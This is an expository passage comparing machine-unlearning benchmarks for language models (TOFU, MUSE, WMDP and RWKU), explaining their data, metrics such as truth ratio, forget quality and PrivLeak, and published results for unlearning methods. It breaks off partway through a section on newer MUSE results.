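# Comparing unlearning benchmarks for privacy, copyright and hazardous knowledge

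## What an unlearning benchmark consists of

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer holds, or no longer shows, some of what it learned. For a large language model (a network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next), the material to remove may be a private person's details, the text of a novel or knowledge of how to make a biological weapon. An unlearning benchmark is a standard test of how well this material has been removed. It fixes a model, the material to remove, a set of questions and a way of scoring the answers, so that people can compare removal methods. Three benchmarks, TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, appear often in the literature, and each was created with a different reason for unlearning in mind.

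### Why anyone would remove knowledge

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is about privacy, and its motivating example is a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article. A model trained on a crawl of the web may answer questions about that person correctly, and the person may want it to stop. European law gives them some support. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) cites Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people demand the erasure of their personal data under certain conditions. It is much less settled what erasure means for a model's weights. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) mentions a fine of 15 million euros that Italy's data-protection authority imposed on OpenAI in 2024 and that a court later overturned.

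In copyright cases, the request to unlearn comes from an author or publisher. The New York Times, for instance, sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on similar text, using BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels.

The purpose of unlearning hazardous knowledge is to prevent misuse, whereas in privacy and copyright cases someone asserts a right over the data. A model that can explain how to reconstruct a virus could help someone build a bioweapon. Developers train models to refuse requests for such information, but users find prompts that get around the refusals (jailbreaks). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that unlearning is safer because a jailbroken model cannot reveal knowledge it does not contain. This argument holds only if unlearning removes the knowledge rather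 than hiding it.

TOFU and MUSE are compliance benchmarks: they test deletions that somebody asks for on privacy or copyright grounds. WMDP is a hazardous-knowledge benchmark.

### The models and the data

Suppose a company trains a model on the biographies of 200 people, and 20 of them later ask for removal.

- The target model is the model before unlearning, which has seen all 200 biographies.
- The forget set is the 20 biographies to remove.
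- The retain set is the other 180.
- The held-out set is a batch of similar biographies that the model never saw. It shows how the model behaves on text that really is new to it.
- The retrained model is a reference model that the company trains in the same way as the target model, but on the 180 alone. Maini and colleagues call it the retain model.

Papers also use "forget set" and "retain set" for the test questions about this material, and often only the context shows which they mean.

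Throwing away the target model and shipping the retrained one would be exact unlearning. The formal definition has to allow for chance, because two training runs on the same data give slightly different models. Xu and colleagues call an unlearning procedure $U$ exact if $U(\theta, D_f)$ has the same probability distribution as $A(D_r)$, where $A$ is the training procedure, $\theta$ is the target model's parameters, $D_f$ is the forget set and $D_r$ is the retain set. No benchmark score can certify exact unlearning, because giving the same answers to a finite list of prompts does not establish that the two distributions are the same.

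Some methods reduce the computation needed for exact unlearning. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes one called SISA, which splits the training data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the sub-models whose shards contained it. But the developer has to set this up before training, and it takes a lot of storage, so it hardly helps with a large language model that already exists. Nearly all work on language models is therefore on approximate unlearning, which means adjusting the target model to try to bring it close to the retrained one. Some approximate methods for simpler models have a mathematical guarantee, but for large language models the evidence is almost always empirical, so benchmarks are especially important.

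Retraining a large model to get a reference is also too expensive, and outsiders rarely have the training data. TOFU and MUSE avoid both problems at modest cost by adding the knowledge to an existing model through fine-tuning (further training on a small data set). They fine-tune one copy of the model with the forget set to produce the target model, and another without it to produce the retrained model.

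Nothing similar is available for hazardous knowledge. A model may have learned virology from any number of unidentified documents, and Xu and colleagues note that a request to remove such knowledge need not correspond to any known subset of the training data. The two kinds of benchmark therefore define success differently. A compliance benchmark can check whether the model behaves like one that never saw the material, while WMDP checks whether the model still picks the right answers. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. On MUSE's news articles, the retrained model scores 33 out of 100 on questions about text it never saw, so a model that scores 0 has forgotten thoroughly but does not behave like one that never saw the text.

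### ROUGE-L, membership inference and AUC

ROUGE-L measures the overlap between two texts on a scale from 0 to 1. It uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. If the right answer is "Her father was a baker in Lima" and the model answers "Her father worked as a baker", the longest shared sequence is "Her father a baker", which has four words. Recall, the share of the right answer that the model reproduced, is 4/7 or 0.57. Precision, the share of the model's own words that match, is 4/6 or 0.67. The F1 score, which combines them, is 0.62. TOFU uses recall and MUSE scores its text completions by F1, so their ROUGE-L figures are not strictly comparable.

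ROUGE gives every word the same weight, as Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*. "Her father was a baker in Cusco" therefore gets a recall of 0.86 if only the city is wrong, even when the question was about the city. A model can also score above zero without knowing the answers. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on questions about TOFU's invented authors before it had seen anything about them.

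Membership inference means telling from a model's outputs whether a given text was in its training data. A model's loss, the error that training reduces, tends to be lower on training text than on comparable new text. An attacker can measure the loss on a passage and guess "member" if it falls below some threshold. Lee and colleagues give the example of a medical diagnosis model, where anyone who can tell that a patient's record was in the training data can connect the patient with the disease, even if the model never repeats a word of the record.

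AUC (area under the curve) summarizes how well such guesses work across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen training passage has a lower loss than a randomly chosen held-out one. If two training passages have losses of 1.2 and 2.0, and two held-out passages have losses of 1.8 and 2.6, the training passage has the lower loss in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 means the guesses are no better than chance.

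MUSE counts in the opposite direction, so the same example would give 0.25. The target model's AUC is close to 0 because the forget set looks more familiar than unseen text in nearly every comparison. The retrained model gets 0.47 on the news articles, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. If an unlearned model's AUC is well above 0.5, the forget set looks less familiar than text the model was never trained on. This is called over-unlearning, and it also reveals that the data was deleted.

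More thorough versions of membership inference compare many models, some trained with the data and some without it. The guidelines for a 2023 unlearning challenge at the NeurIPS conference called for more than 500 copies of the model. Maini and colleagues ruled this out for language models because it was too expensive.

### The four parts of a benchmark

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, break an unlearning benchmark down as follows:

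1. A model, sometimes with data for fine-tuning it first so that it definitely knows the material.
2. Data for unlearning, meaning text to forget and text to retain that a method may train on.
3. Test questions, some about what the model should have forgotten and some about what it should still know.
4. Metrics that turn the answers into scores.

The second and third parts can be nearly identical or quite different. In TOFU, a method trains on question-and-answer pairs about the forgotten authors, and the test draws on those same pairs. In WMDP, a method trains on documents and is then tested with multiple-choice questions. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which tests a new unlearning method on WMDP, reports that the biosecurity documents are the PubMed papers behind the test questions and the cybersecurity documents are passages from the code-hosting site GitHub. The text to retain is general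 biology and general computer science from the same two sites. A good score on WMDP therefore requires some transfer from one form of text to another, which a good score on TOFU may not.

Not every benchmark specifies all four parts. Thaker and colleagues warn that when a benchmark supplies no data for unlearning, developers use the test questions, directly or indirectly, and end up with a method that fits little beyond those questions. They also see a problem when the forget and retain material overlap. WMDP's retain questions include virology questions from MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects. These questions test neighbouring knowledge, which is permitted knowledge close in subject to the forget set. If some of it depends on what the model was supposed to forget, successful unlearning should lower the retain score, and the benchmark would count that as damage.

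### Four benchmarks side by side

The table adds a fourth benchmark, RWKU (Real World Knowledge Unlearning), whose targets are 200 famous people.

| Benchmark | What is removed | Where the knowledge came from | Retrained model? | Form of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about 2, 10 or 20 of 200 invented authors | Fine-tuning | Yes | Question and answer |
| MUSE | BBC news articles; the Harry Potter books | Fine-tuning | Yes | Text completion; question and answer |
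| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry | General training, including pretraining | No | Multiple choice with four options |
| RWKU | Knowledge about 200 famous people | Pretraining | No | Fill-in-the-blank; question and answer; adversarial prompts |

The third column probably matters most for interpreting a score. Pretraining is the long first stage of training on general text, and whatever a model learned there is hard to separate from everything else it knows. Fine-tuning gives the experimenter control. For example, TOFU uses fictitious authors, so the fine-tuning data is the only source of facts about them. Ren and colleagues see two problems with fine-tuning. First, fine-tuned models tend to lose earlier or recent knowledge under any further training, so a drop on the forget questions may be partly due to this rather than to the unlearning method. Second,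 fine-tuning on a small synthetic data set can damage the model's general knowledge, which makes it hard to tell how much damage the unlearning did.

Benchmarks without fine-tuning have the reverse problem of showing that the model knew the material to begin with. RWKU's creators checked this by hand, according to Qiu and colleagues, who consider such a check hard to do reliably. WMDP instead aims for the knowledge to be absent after unlearning, whether or not a given model had it before.

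### The methods that come up most often

All of these change the weights of the model by further training.

- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, raising the loss on the forget set.
- Gradient difference does the same while continuing ordinary training on the retain set.
- NPO (negative preference optimization) also lowers the probability of the forget set, but eases off on each example as its probability falls relative to the target model, which slows the collapse that gradient ascent tends to cause.
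- SimNPO is a variant of NPO that adjusts for the length of the answer.
- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the model's internal activations on forget text towards a fixed random vector and holds those on retain text near their original values.
- "I don't know" training teaches the model to answer forget questions with a phrase of that kind.

Ren and colleagues sort such methods by intention. Gradient ascent and NPO are meant to remove knowledge, while RMU and "I don't know" training are meant to suppress it, leaving it in the model but out of the answers. They argue that gradient ascent mostly suppresses knowledge in practice, since the "removed" answers can come back under adversarial prompts or after a little further training. They think suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge, but that data-protection law may require removal. The first claim fits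 poorly with the case for WMDP, in which unlearning's whole advantage over refusal training was that a jailbreak would find no hazardous knowledge in the model.

### How concentrated the field is

Thaker and colleagues reviewed the 72 papers from 2024 on a public reading list of unlearning research. Of these, 82% evaluated their methods with forget and retain questions, and 31% used TOFU or WMDP. Almost half of the papers used one of the five most popular forget sets, and those papers received over 80% of the citations. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that the reading list may reflect the tastes of whoever maintains it. Several papers tested only on WMDP, although its creators had warned that this could give a false sense of safety.

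A newer count can be compiled from the survey by Qiu and colleagues, which covers more than 180 papers published since 2021 and lists the papers that use each benchmark. It lists 31 for TOFU, 17 for WMDP, 10 for MUSE and 3 for RWKU. Seven papers appear under both TOFU and WMDP, so 41 use at least one of those two. This count is not directly comparable with the 31% for 2024, because the survey covers more years and a different selection of papers, but TOFU's lead is clear enough. *K-Bench* (September 2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, still described TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as dominant. A shared toolkit, *OpenUnlearning* (2025), now runs all three.

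Few researchers had used TOFU, MUSE and WMDP together by the time of the survey. The survey lists only two papers under all three, including the one that introduced SimNPO.

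## Testing a privacy deletion with TOFU

TOFU imitates a private person's deletion request because Maini and colleagues expect people to exercise the right to be forgotten mainly over rare documents. Presidents and pop stars appear in so many documents that it is hard to define what forgetting them would mean, and they have a weaker case for removal. TOFU uses 200 invented authors instead of real private people because an evaluator could not easily tell how often a model had read about a real person.

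### The data and the steps of a run

GPT-4 wrote 20 question-and-answer pairs about each author, 4,000 in all. In a first attempt with a generic prompt, most of the authors were born between 1970 and 1980, very often in August, and their book titles were full of "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". These patterns come from GPT-4's training data, so another model might have the same patterns and guess some facts without having learned them. For the final version, Maini and colleagues specified each author's birthplace, gender, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in the prompt, and took words for the book titles from a list of real books.

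A run has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the target model and the retrained model. Training on all 4,000 pairs raises Llama-2-7B's ROUGE-L recall on the answers from 0.36 to 0.98.
2. Apply the unlearning method to the target model. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors, which means 40, 200 or 400 questions. The method may also train on the retain set, but its computation may grow only in proportion to the forget set, because a company with a huge model cannot start a huge training run for every request.
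3. Question the unlearned model and the retrained model, and compare.

The questions fall into four groups. The first is about the forgotten authors. *Forget What Comes Next* lists the others as 400 questions about the remaining invented authors, 100 about real authors and 117 about world facts. The last two groups show whether unlearning has damaged what the model knew before fine-tuning.

### Probability and the truth ratio

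TOFU takes three measurements on each question. One is ROUGE-L recall. Another is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, adjusted for length:

$$P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ is the answer and $|a|$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer. Without the adjustment, long answers would always look improbable. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.8, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.11 and a 20-token answer 0.01, but the adjustment makes both 0.8. For questions about real authors and world facts, TOFU uses multiple choice and divides the probability of the right answer by the sum of the probabilities of all the options.

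The third measurement is the truth ratio, which compares wrong answers with the right one. One TOFU question asks what genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in, and the right answer is historical fiction. GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of that answer and, for each question, five wrong answers in a similar form, such as one that names romance. The truth ratio is

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(w_i \mid q)^{1/|w_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

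where $\tilde a$ is the paraphrased right answer and $w_1$ to $w_5$ are the wrong ones. The paraphrase matters because the target model trained on the exact wording of the original answer, which may therefore have an inflated probability.

Suppose the target model gives the paraphrase a length-adjusted probability of 0.6 and the five wrong answers 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3. The wrong answers average 0.2, so $R$ = 0.2/0.6 = 0.33, and the paraphrase is three times as likely as the average wrong answer. If unlearning lowers the paraphrase to 0.2 and leaves the wrong answers unchanged, $R$ rises to 1, and the paraphrase is only as likely as the average wrong answer. The truth ratio can therefore reveal remaining knowledge when a model has stopped giving the right answer but still assigns it a higher probability than the alternatives.

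Some published truth ratios rise as a model forgets, while others fall. TOFU's rises from 0.33 to 1 in the example above. The *OpenUnlearning* toolkit divides the probability of the right answer by the sum of the right and wrong probabilities, so its ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.5.

### Forget quality

The unlearned model's truth ratios should resemble the retrained model's. They need not equal 1, since even a model that never saw an author may give some answers a higher probability than others. TOFU therefore computes the truth ratio for every forget question with both models and tests whether the two sets of values are similarly distributed.

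It uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for this. For any value $x$, let $F_U(x)$ be the share of the unlearned model's truth ratios that are at most $x$, and $F_R(x)$ the same share for the retrained model. The test finds the largest gap between the two:

$$D = \sup_x |F_U(x) - F_R(x)|$$

If 30% of the unlearned model's truth ratios are at most 0.5 and 45% of the retrained model's are, the gap at 0.5 is 0.15. The test turns the largest gap at any point into a p-value. This p-value, called the forget quality, is roughly the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

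The developer hopes for a high p-value, which means that the test did not detect a difference between the unlearned model and a retrained model that never saw the forget set. A value under the customary 0.05 means that it did. In most research the hoped-for result is a low p-value, because it lets the researcher reject the assumption that there is no difference. The test detects differences in both directions, so a model will also fail if it rates the right answers as far less likely than the retrained model does.

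Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, particularly with few questions. By Maini and colleagues' formula, a largest gap of 0.15 has a p-value of about 0.0002 with 400 questions but 0.81 with 40. A model can therefore pass fairly easily on the smallest forget set, and p-values from forget sets of different sizes are not comparable.

Maini and colleagues tested forget quality on models whose training history they knew. Retrained models that were trained without different numbers of authors were hard to tell apart on the forget questions, with p-values from 0.77 to 0.99. The target model before any unlearning correctly failed, scoring about $10^{-19}$ on the 20-author forget set. The original Llama-2-7B, which had seen none of the 200 authors, scored 0.17 against the retrained model for 2 authors, 0.03 for 10 and 0.003 for 20. Maini and colleagues treat these as passes,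 but the last two are below 0.05. Forget quality measures resemblance to one particular retrained model rather than ignorance of the forgotten authors. A model that knows nothing about them can evidently fail, probably because the retrained model has picked up the style of the answers from the other authors.

Forget quality can also err in the other direction, by giving a broken model a high score. Maini and colleagues warn that a model that produces gibberish may give right and wrong answers similarly tiny probabilities, and so match the retrained model's truth ratios. Not every broken model does this, and one with random weights scored about $10^{-19}$, but this risk is why TOFU never reports forget quality alone.

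### Model utility

The companion score, model utility, measures performance on what the model should still know. It combines nine numbers: probability, ROUGE-L recall and truth ratio, each on the retained authors, the real authors and the world facts. The truth ratio $R$ is converted to $1 - R$, or to 0 if $R$ is above 1, so that higher is always better.

TOFU combines them with a harmonic mean, which divides nine by the sum of the nine reciprocals. If eight of the values are 0.9 and one is 0.1, the result is

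$$\frac{9}{8/0.9 + 1/0.1} = \frac{9}{18.9} = 0.48$$

The ordinary mean would be 0.81, which would hide that the model had almost completely lost one ability. If any of the nine values is zero, utility is zero.

Healthy models score much lower than 1 on utility. For Llama-2-7B, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.63 for the target model and 0.58 for the model retrained without 2 authors. A utility of 0.6 therefore doesn't indicate damage, which is better measured by the fraction of the target model's utility that remains after unlearning. This fraction can exceed 100%, as *Forget What Comes Next* found for NPO and for UNDIAL, which trains a model towards its own predictions with the forgotten tokens made less likely. Both methods also train on the retain set, and the utility test includes questions from that set, so part of the gain comes from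 the extra training.

### The baseline methods of 2024

Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods: gradient ascent, gradient difference, "I don't know" training and KL minimization. KL minimization raises the loss on the forget set while holding the model's predictions on the retain set close to those of the target model.

With 2 authors to forget, none of the four methods reached a forget-quality p-value of 0.05. Llama-2-7B never exceeded 0.01 and the smaller Phi-1.5 stayed under 0.001, although utility dropped little. Increasing the training from five passes through the forget set to ten did not help Phi-1.5. On larger forget sets, some models did reach a high forget quality, but by then they were unusable. After two passes of KL minimization, Llama-2-7B answered a question about an author's next career step with a phrase that ended in "running running running".

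With gradient difference and "I don't know" training, utility also fell sharply while forget quality rose, then recovered while forget quality fell again. A published score for such a method depends heavily on when its developers stopped training.

These four results are now mainly of historical interest. Later papers still compare new methods with gradient ascent and gradient difference, but beating those two is not much of an achievement.

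### Repeated questions and newer models

TOFU's original test has a flaw that affects many published scores. It repeats the forget questions word for word from fine-tuning and unlearning, and paraphrases only the answers used in the truth ratio. An unlearning method could change how the model responds to those exact questions but leave the knowledge accessible to anyone who rephrases them.

*OpenUnlearning* tests with paraphrased questions. It also replaces the old Phi-1.5 and Llama-2 starting models with Llama-3 models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, because users had run into poor quality and tokenization problems with the old ones. It adds a held-out set of new invented authors, which GPT-4 wrote from the original prompts, so that TOFU can support membership inference. These changes improve the benchmark, but two papers can now both report "TOFU" results from different models and questions.

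### What good methods score in 2025 and 2026

*OpenUnlearning* (2025) compared eight methods for forgetting 20 authors on Llama-3.2-1B, with 27 tuning trials for each method. It ranked them by the harmonic mean of three scores, not by forget quality: memorization (how little the model still knows of the forget set), privacy (how closely membership inference on the model matches the result for the retrained model) and utility. A second ranking leaves out privacy. The table shows four of the methods.

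| Model | Memorization, privacy and utility | Memorization and utility only |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.009 | 0.87 |

(The paper prints 0.58 for the retrained model in both rankings, but its memorization and utility scores of 0.31 and 0.99 give 0.47 in the second.)

Gradient difference comes last of the eight methods in the first ranking but first in the second. The second ranking rewards over-unlearning, because the memorization score keeps rising as a model retains less information, even once it retains less than the retrained model. The first ranking is more relevant to a privacy deletion, and SimNPO comes close to the retrained model on it.

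The best forget-quality figures here come from Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*. Their method, PerTA, builds on an older one that fine-tunes a copy of the base model on the forget set alone, records how each parameter changed, and subtracts those changes from the target model. PerTA subtracts less from parameters that matter more to the retain set than to the forget set. They report the logarithm of forget quality, averaged over the three forget-set sizes, so a perfect score is 0.

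| Llama-3.2-1B | Average log forget quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | −11.8 | 0.60 |
| Gradient ascent | −81.1 | 0.20 |
| NPO | −4.8 | 0.20 |
| Plain subtraction | −6.2 | 0.50 |
| PerTA | −0.7 | 0.56 |

If the logarithms are to base 10, as the figure for the target model suggests, PerTA's score corresponds to a typical p-value of about 0.2, well above 0.05, though an average can hide a failure on one of the three forget sets. PerTA keeps 93% of the target model's utility, and almost all of it on the 3-billion-parameter model. But utility doesn't capture all of the damage. Cai and colleagues also measured extraction strength, which is high when a model needs only a little of a memorized text to complete the rest exactly. On the retained authors it fell from 0.74 to 0.38, so the model lost about half of its exact recall of them. Gradient ascent left the model much further from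 the retrained model than it had been before unlearning.

Results on the older models are much worse. Wang and colleagues published a new method, UUE, in November 2026 and compared it with eight existing ones. With 2 authors to forget, UUE scored 0.054 on Phi-1.5 and 0.027 on Llama-2-7B, and no existing method scored above 0.015. With 10 authors, every method scored below 0.000001. Wang and colleagues describe UUE's forgetting as consistently strong. It did beat the other methods, but in three of the four settings the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test still distinguished its model from the retrained one.

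Lizzo and Heck are more optimistic, reporting in their survey that their own method, UNLEARN, passes the threshold on all three forget sets with almost no loss of utility. But the survey defines forget quality as a comparison with the original model, and under that definition a high p-value would mean that unlearning had changed nothing. The survey also places another method, FLAT, just below the threshold, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 0.003 for FLAT on Phi-1.5 with 2 authors to forget, the same score as the target model before unlearning. UNLEARN's result needs an independent run before anyone relies on it.

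Other 2026 papers are hard to set beside these because they report different quantities:

- *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) turns the sign of the logarithm around, so that lower is better, and gives utility as a percentage lost. Its Llama-3.2-1B target model starts at 2.9 for 2 authors and 20.8 for 20, which is a useful baseline for judging anyone's log scores on that model.
- *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports log forget quality only for models that keep at least 95% of their original utility. This is a sensible rule, since it excludes the gibberish.
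- *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) uses a percentage called forget efficacy. Its method gets 77% with 20 authors on Llama-3.1-8B, with a utility of 72%, but there is no way to convert that into a p-value.
- *Cascade* (2026) drops forget quality from its TOFU tables and reports probability, ROUGE and extraction strength on the forget set.

*Forget What Comes Next* also leaves out forget quality. It looks for the setting at which an unlearned model's ROUGE-L recall on the forget questions matches the retrained model's. With 2 authors to forget, its method PINT reached 0.417 against the retrained model's 0.408. PINT's answers can also resemble the retrained model's. The target model correctly said that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer, while the retrained model made up a doctor and a military officer, and PINT's model an actor and a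 professor of literature. With 20 authors, though, a setting chosen to bring ROUGE close to the retrained model's produced some fluent inventions and some strings of nonsense words. Readers can't tell these apart from a ROUGE score, so they should ask for sample answers along with any TOFU score.

### What TOFU leaves out

Maini and colleagues list several omissions in TOFU, including that it only tests the removal of everything about a person. Someone might instead want a model to forget a single fact, such as a former address, and still answer other questions about them. *Forget What Comes Next* tests this with 1,024 invented people, each with an occupation and a university major. The model had to forget the occupations of 256 of them and keep the majors. RMU and PINT both brought accuracy on occupations close to guessing, but accuracy on majors fell from 99% to 19% with RMU, while PINT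 kept it at 97%. TOFU's scores would not have shown this difference, because TOFU doesn't test whether a method can remove one fact about a person and keep another.

TOFU also gives the developer the exact forget set. A company that receives a real deletion request first has to find the relevant text among trillions of tokens, and the person may appear under a nickname or in someone else's story. The retain set is just as unrealistic. TOFU supplies the exact data the model should still know, in the same format as the forget set, whereas a company would have to choose a substitute. Maini and colleagues suggest text close in subject to the forget set, and say that a later version of TOFU could forbid the original retain data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the full retain set is often unavailable in practice, but the substitute they use with TOFU still includes samples about the other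 invented authors.

Finally, TOFU does not test the removal of knowledge from pretraining. Models learn all of TOFU's facts in fine-tuning, so a good score is only indirect evidence that a method would remove facts about a real person that a model learned in pretraining.

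## Testing the removal of copyrighted text with MUSE and tests of looser copying

An author or publisher who wants a work removed from a model usually cares about long passages of real text, which TOFU's short answers about invented people represent poorly. MUSE uses real news articles and novels, and tests whether a model still reproduces their text and whether it can answer questions about them. Other benchmarks test whether the model paraphrases the works or reuses their plots and characters, which MUSE does not.

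### News articles and Harry Potter

Lee and colleagues built MUSE on two collections of text. The first, News, consists of BBC articles from after August 2023, which they divided at random into a forget set of 0.8 million tokens, a retain set of 1.6 million and a held-out set of 2 million. The starting model for News, Llama-2-7B, came out before the articles did, so it cannot have learned them in pretraining. The second collection, Books, has a forget set of 1.1 million tokens and a held-out set of 0.6 million, both from the Harry Potter novels, and a retain set of 0.5 million from a Harry Potter fan wiki. Its starting model, ICLM-7B, was not pretrained on the novels. For comparison, TOFU has about 0.15 million tokens.

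A method may train on some retained text, but MUSE, unlike TOFU, sets aside a separate portion for this and tests on the rest.

GPT-4 wrote the questions. Given a 2,048-token excerpt, it had to produce a question that only the excerpt could answer, with a short answer copied exactly from the text. One question asks what share of Israel's arms imports between 2019 and 2023 came from the US (69%). Lee and colleagues discarded any pair whose answer did not appear word for word in the excerpt, but this check can't catch every bad question. One of their samples from the fan wiki asks for the spell that opens things and gives "Portuguese" as the answer.

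### The six criteria

Three of MUSE's criteria reflect what the owner of the data would want:

1. No verbatim memorization: the model does not reproduce the text.
2. No knowledge memorization: the model cannot answer questions about the text.
3. No privacy leakage: nobody can tell that the text was in the training data.

The other three matter to the company that runs the model:

4. Utility preservation: the model can still answer questions about the retain set.
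5. Scalability: the method copes with larger forget sets.
6. Sustainability: the method copes with several requests in a row.

To measure verbatim memorization, MUSE gives the model $f$ the first $l$ tokens of a passage $x$ from the forget set $D_f$ and compares its continuation with the real one:

$$\text{VerbMem} = \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x \in D_f} \text{ROUGE}\big(f(x_{[:l]}),\, x_{[l+1:]}\big)$$

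Knowledge memorization is the average overlap between the model's answers and the right answers $a$ to the questions $q$ about the forget set:

$$\text{KnowMem} = \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{(q,a) \in D_f} \text{ROUGE}\big(f(q),\, a\big)$$

Both metrics use ROUGE-L on a scale from 0 to 100, and MUSE treats a lower score as better even when it is below the retrained model's score. Utility is calculated the same way as KnowMem, but with questions about the retain set.

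### PrivLeak

The privacy criterion relies on a membership-inference method called Min-K% Prob, which looks at the least probable tokens in a passage. A model that has trained on a passage rarely gives any of its tokens a very low probability. MUSE computes the AUC for telling the forget set from the held-out set, then compares it with the retrained model's:

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

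On News, the retrained model's AUC is 0.47. If an unlearned model has an AUC of 0.97, PrivLeak is (0.97 − 0.47)/0.47, or about +106%, a sign of over-unlearning. An AUC of 0.02 gives about −96%, which is under-unlearning, because the forget set still looks like training data.

MUSE's target range for PrivLeak is −5% to +5%, which on News means an AUC between about 0.45 and 0.49. PrivLeak also depends on the retrained model's AUC. If that were 0.6, the same AUC of 0.97 would give only +62%.

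### Results on the news articles

Lee and colleagues tested eight methods. Three were gradient ascent, gradient difference and KL minimization. Another three were the corresponding versions of NPO: NPO alone, NPO with training on the data to be retained, and NPO with the constraint on predictions used in KL minimization.

The remaining two methods start by training the target model further on the forget set until it overfits. Task vectors subtract the resulting change in the weights from the target model's weights. Who's Harry Potter, named after the 2023 paper that introduced it, lowers the probability of each next token that the extra training made more likely, without changing the target model's weights.

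| Model | Verbatim memorization | Knowledge memorization | PrivLeak (%) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | +5.2 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.0 | +108.1 | 27.3 |
| KL minimization | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | +24.4 | 0 |
| NPO with retain training | 1.2 | 54.6 | +105.8 | 40.5 |
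| NPO with KL constraint | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | +109.6 | 28.3 |

These figures come from the July 2024 preprint. Lee and colleagues published the paper at the ICLR conference in 2025 with the same main findings. That version lists Weijia Shi as first author, so later papers often cite MUSE as Shi and colleagues.

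No method comes close to the retrained model on all four measures. Gradient ascent has perfect memorization scores and narrowly misses the privacy range, but it leaves the model with zero utility. The near miss on privacy is probably a coincidence, because on Books gradient ascent also reduces memorization and utility to zero, but PrivLeak is −25%.

Differences of a few points mean little. The 95% confidence interval for the retrained model's knowledge score runs from 26.8 to 39.5, so gradient difference's score of 31.0 is indistinguishable from the retrained model's. The interval for NPO with retain training runs from 47.5 to 61.5 and overlaps with the target model's, so the test gives only weak evidence that the method removed any knowledge.

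The results also depend on when training stopped. Lee and colleagues ran each of the six trained methods for up to ten passes and stopped after the first pass in which utility fell below the retrained model's. On News, the target model starts only 0.2 points above the retrained model, and gradient ascent and NPO reduced utility to zero after one pass. On Books, the target model starts below the retrained model, at 66.9 against 74.5, which may be why four of the six methods ran for only one pass. A method with a smaller learning rate or more frequent checks could have stopped at a better point.

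The preprint's text and labels do not always match the numbers in its table. According to the introduction, task vectors are especially effective at removing memorization, but in the table they remove almost none. The table also labels Who's Harry Potter as under-unlearning on News, although its result of +109.6% is over-unlearning by MUSE's formula.

### When the measures disagree

NPO with retain training cuts verbatim memorization to 1.2, far below the retrained model's 20.8, but leaves knowledge memorization at 54.6, well above the retrained model's 33.1. The model no longer reproduces the rest of a BBC article when given its opening, but it can still answer many questions about the article's content.

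This is probably because the method trains on the articles themselves. It lowers the probability of particular word sequences, and a small change early in a passage is enough to disrupt the rest of a recitation. A question asks for the same fact in different words, and the answer may be only two or three words long. The PrivLeak score of +105.8% fits this explanation, since it means the articles look much less familiar to the model than new text, even though the model can still supply the facts in them. A model can therefore be over-unlearned on the wording of a text while it is under-unlearned on the content.

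Who's Harry Potter has similarly mixed results on Books. Its verbatim score of 18.0 is close to the retrained model's 14.3, but its knowledge score of 55.7 is much closer to the target model's 59.4 than to the retrained model's 28.9. The verbatim score alone would suggest that the method had nearly matched retraining.

On News, gradient difference gets both memorization scores down to the retrained model's level or lower, but it fails on privacy and halves the model's utility. An average of the four measures would hide these differences, so anyone publishing MUSE results should report each score separately.

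### Newer results on MUSE

Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, avoid changing the large model at all. They train two small models, one on the forget set and one on the retain set, and use the difference between them to steer the large one. If $\ell_P$ stands for the large model's logits (its raw scores for each possible next token), $\ell_p$ for those of the small model that saw the forget set and $\ell_q$ for those of the other, the adjusted logits are

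$$\hat\ell = \ell_P + \alpha(\ell_q - \ell_p)$$

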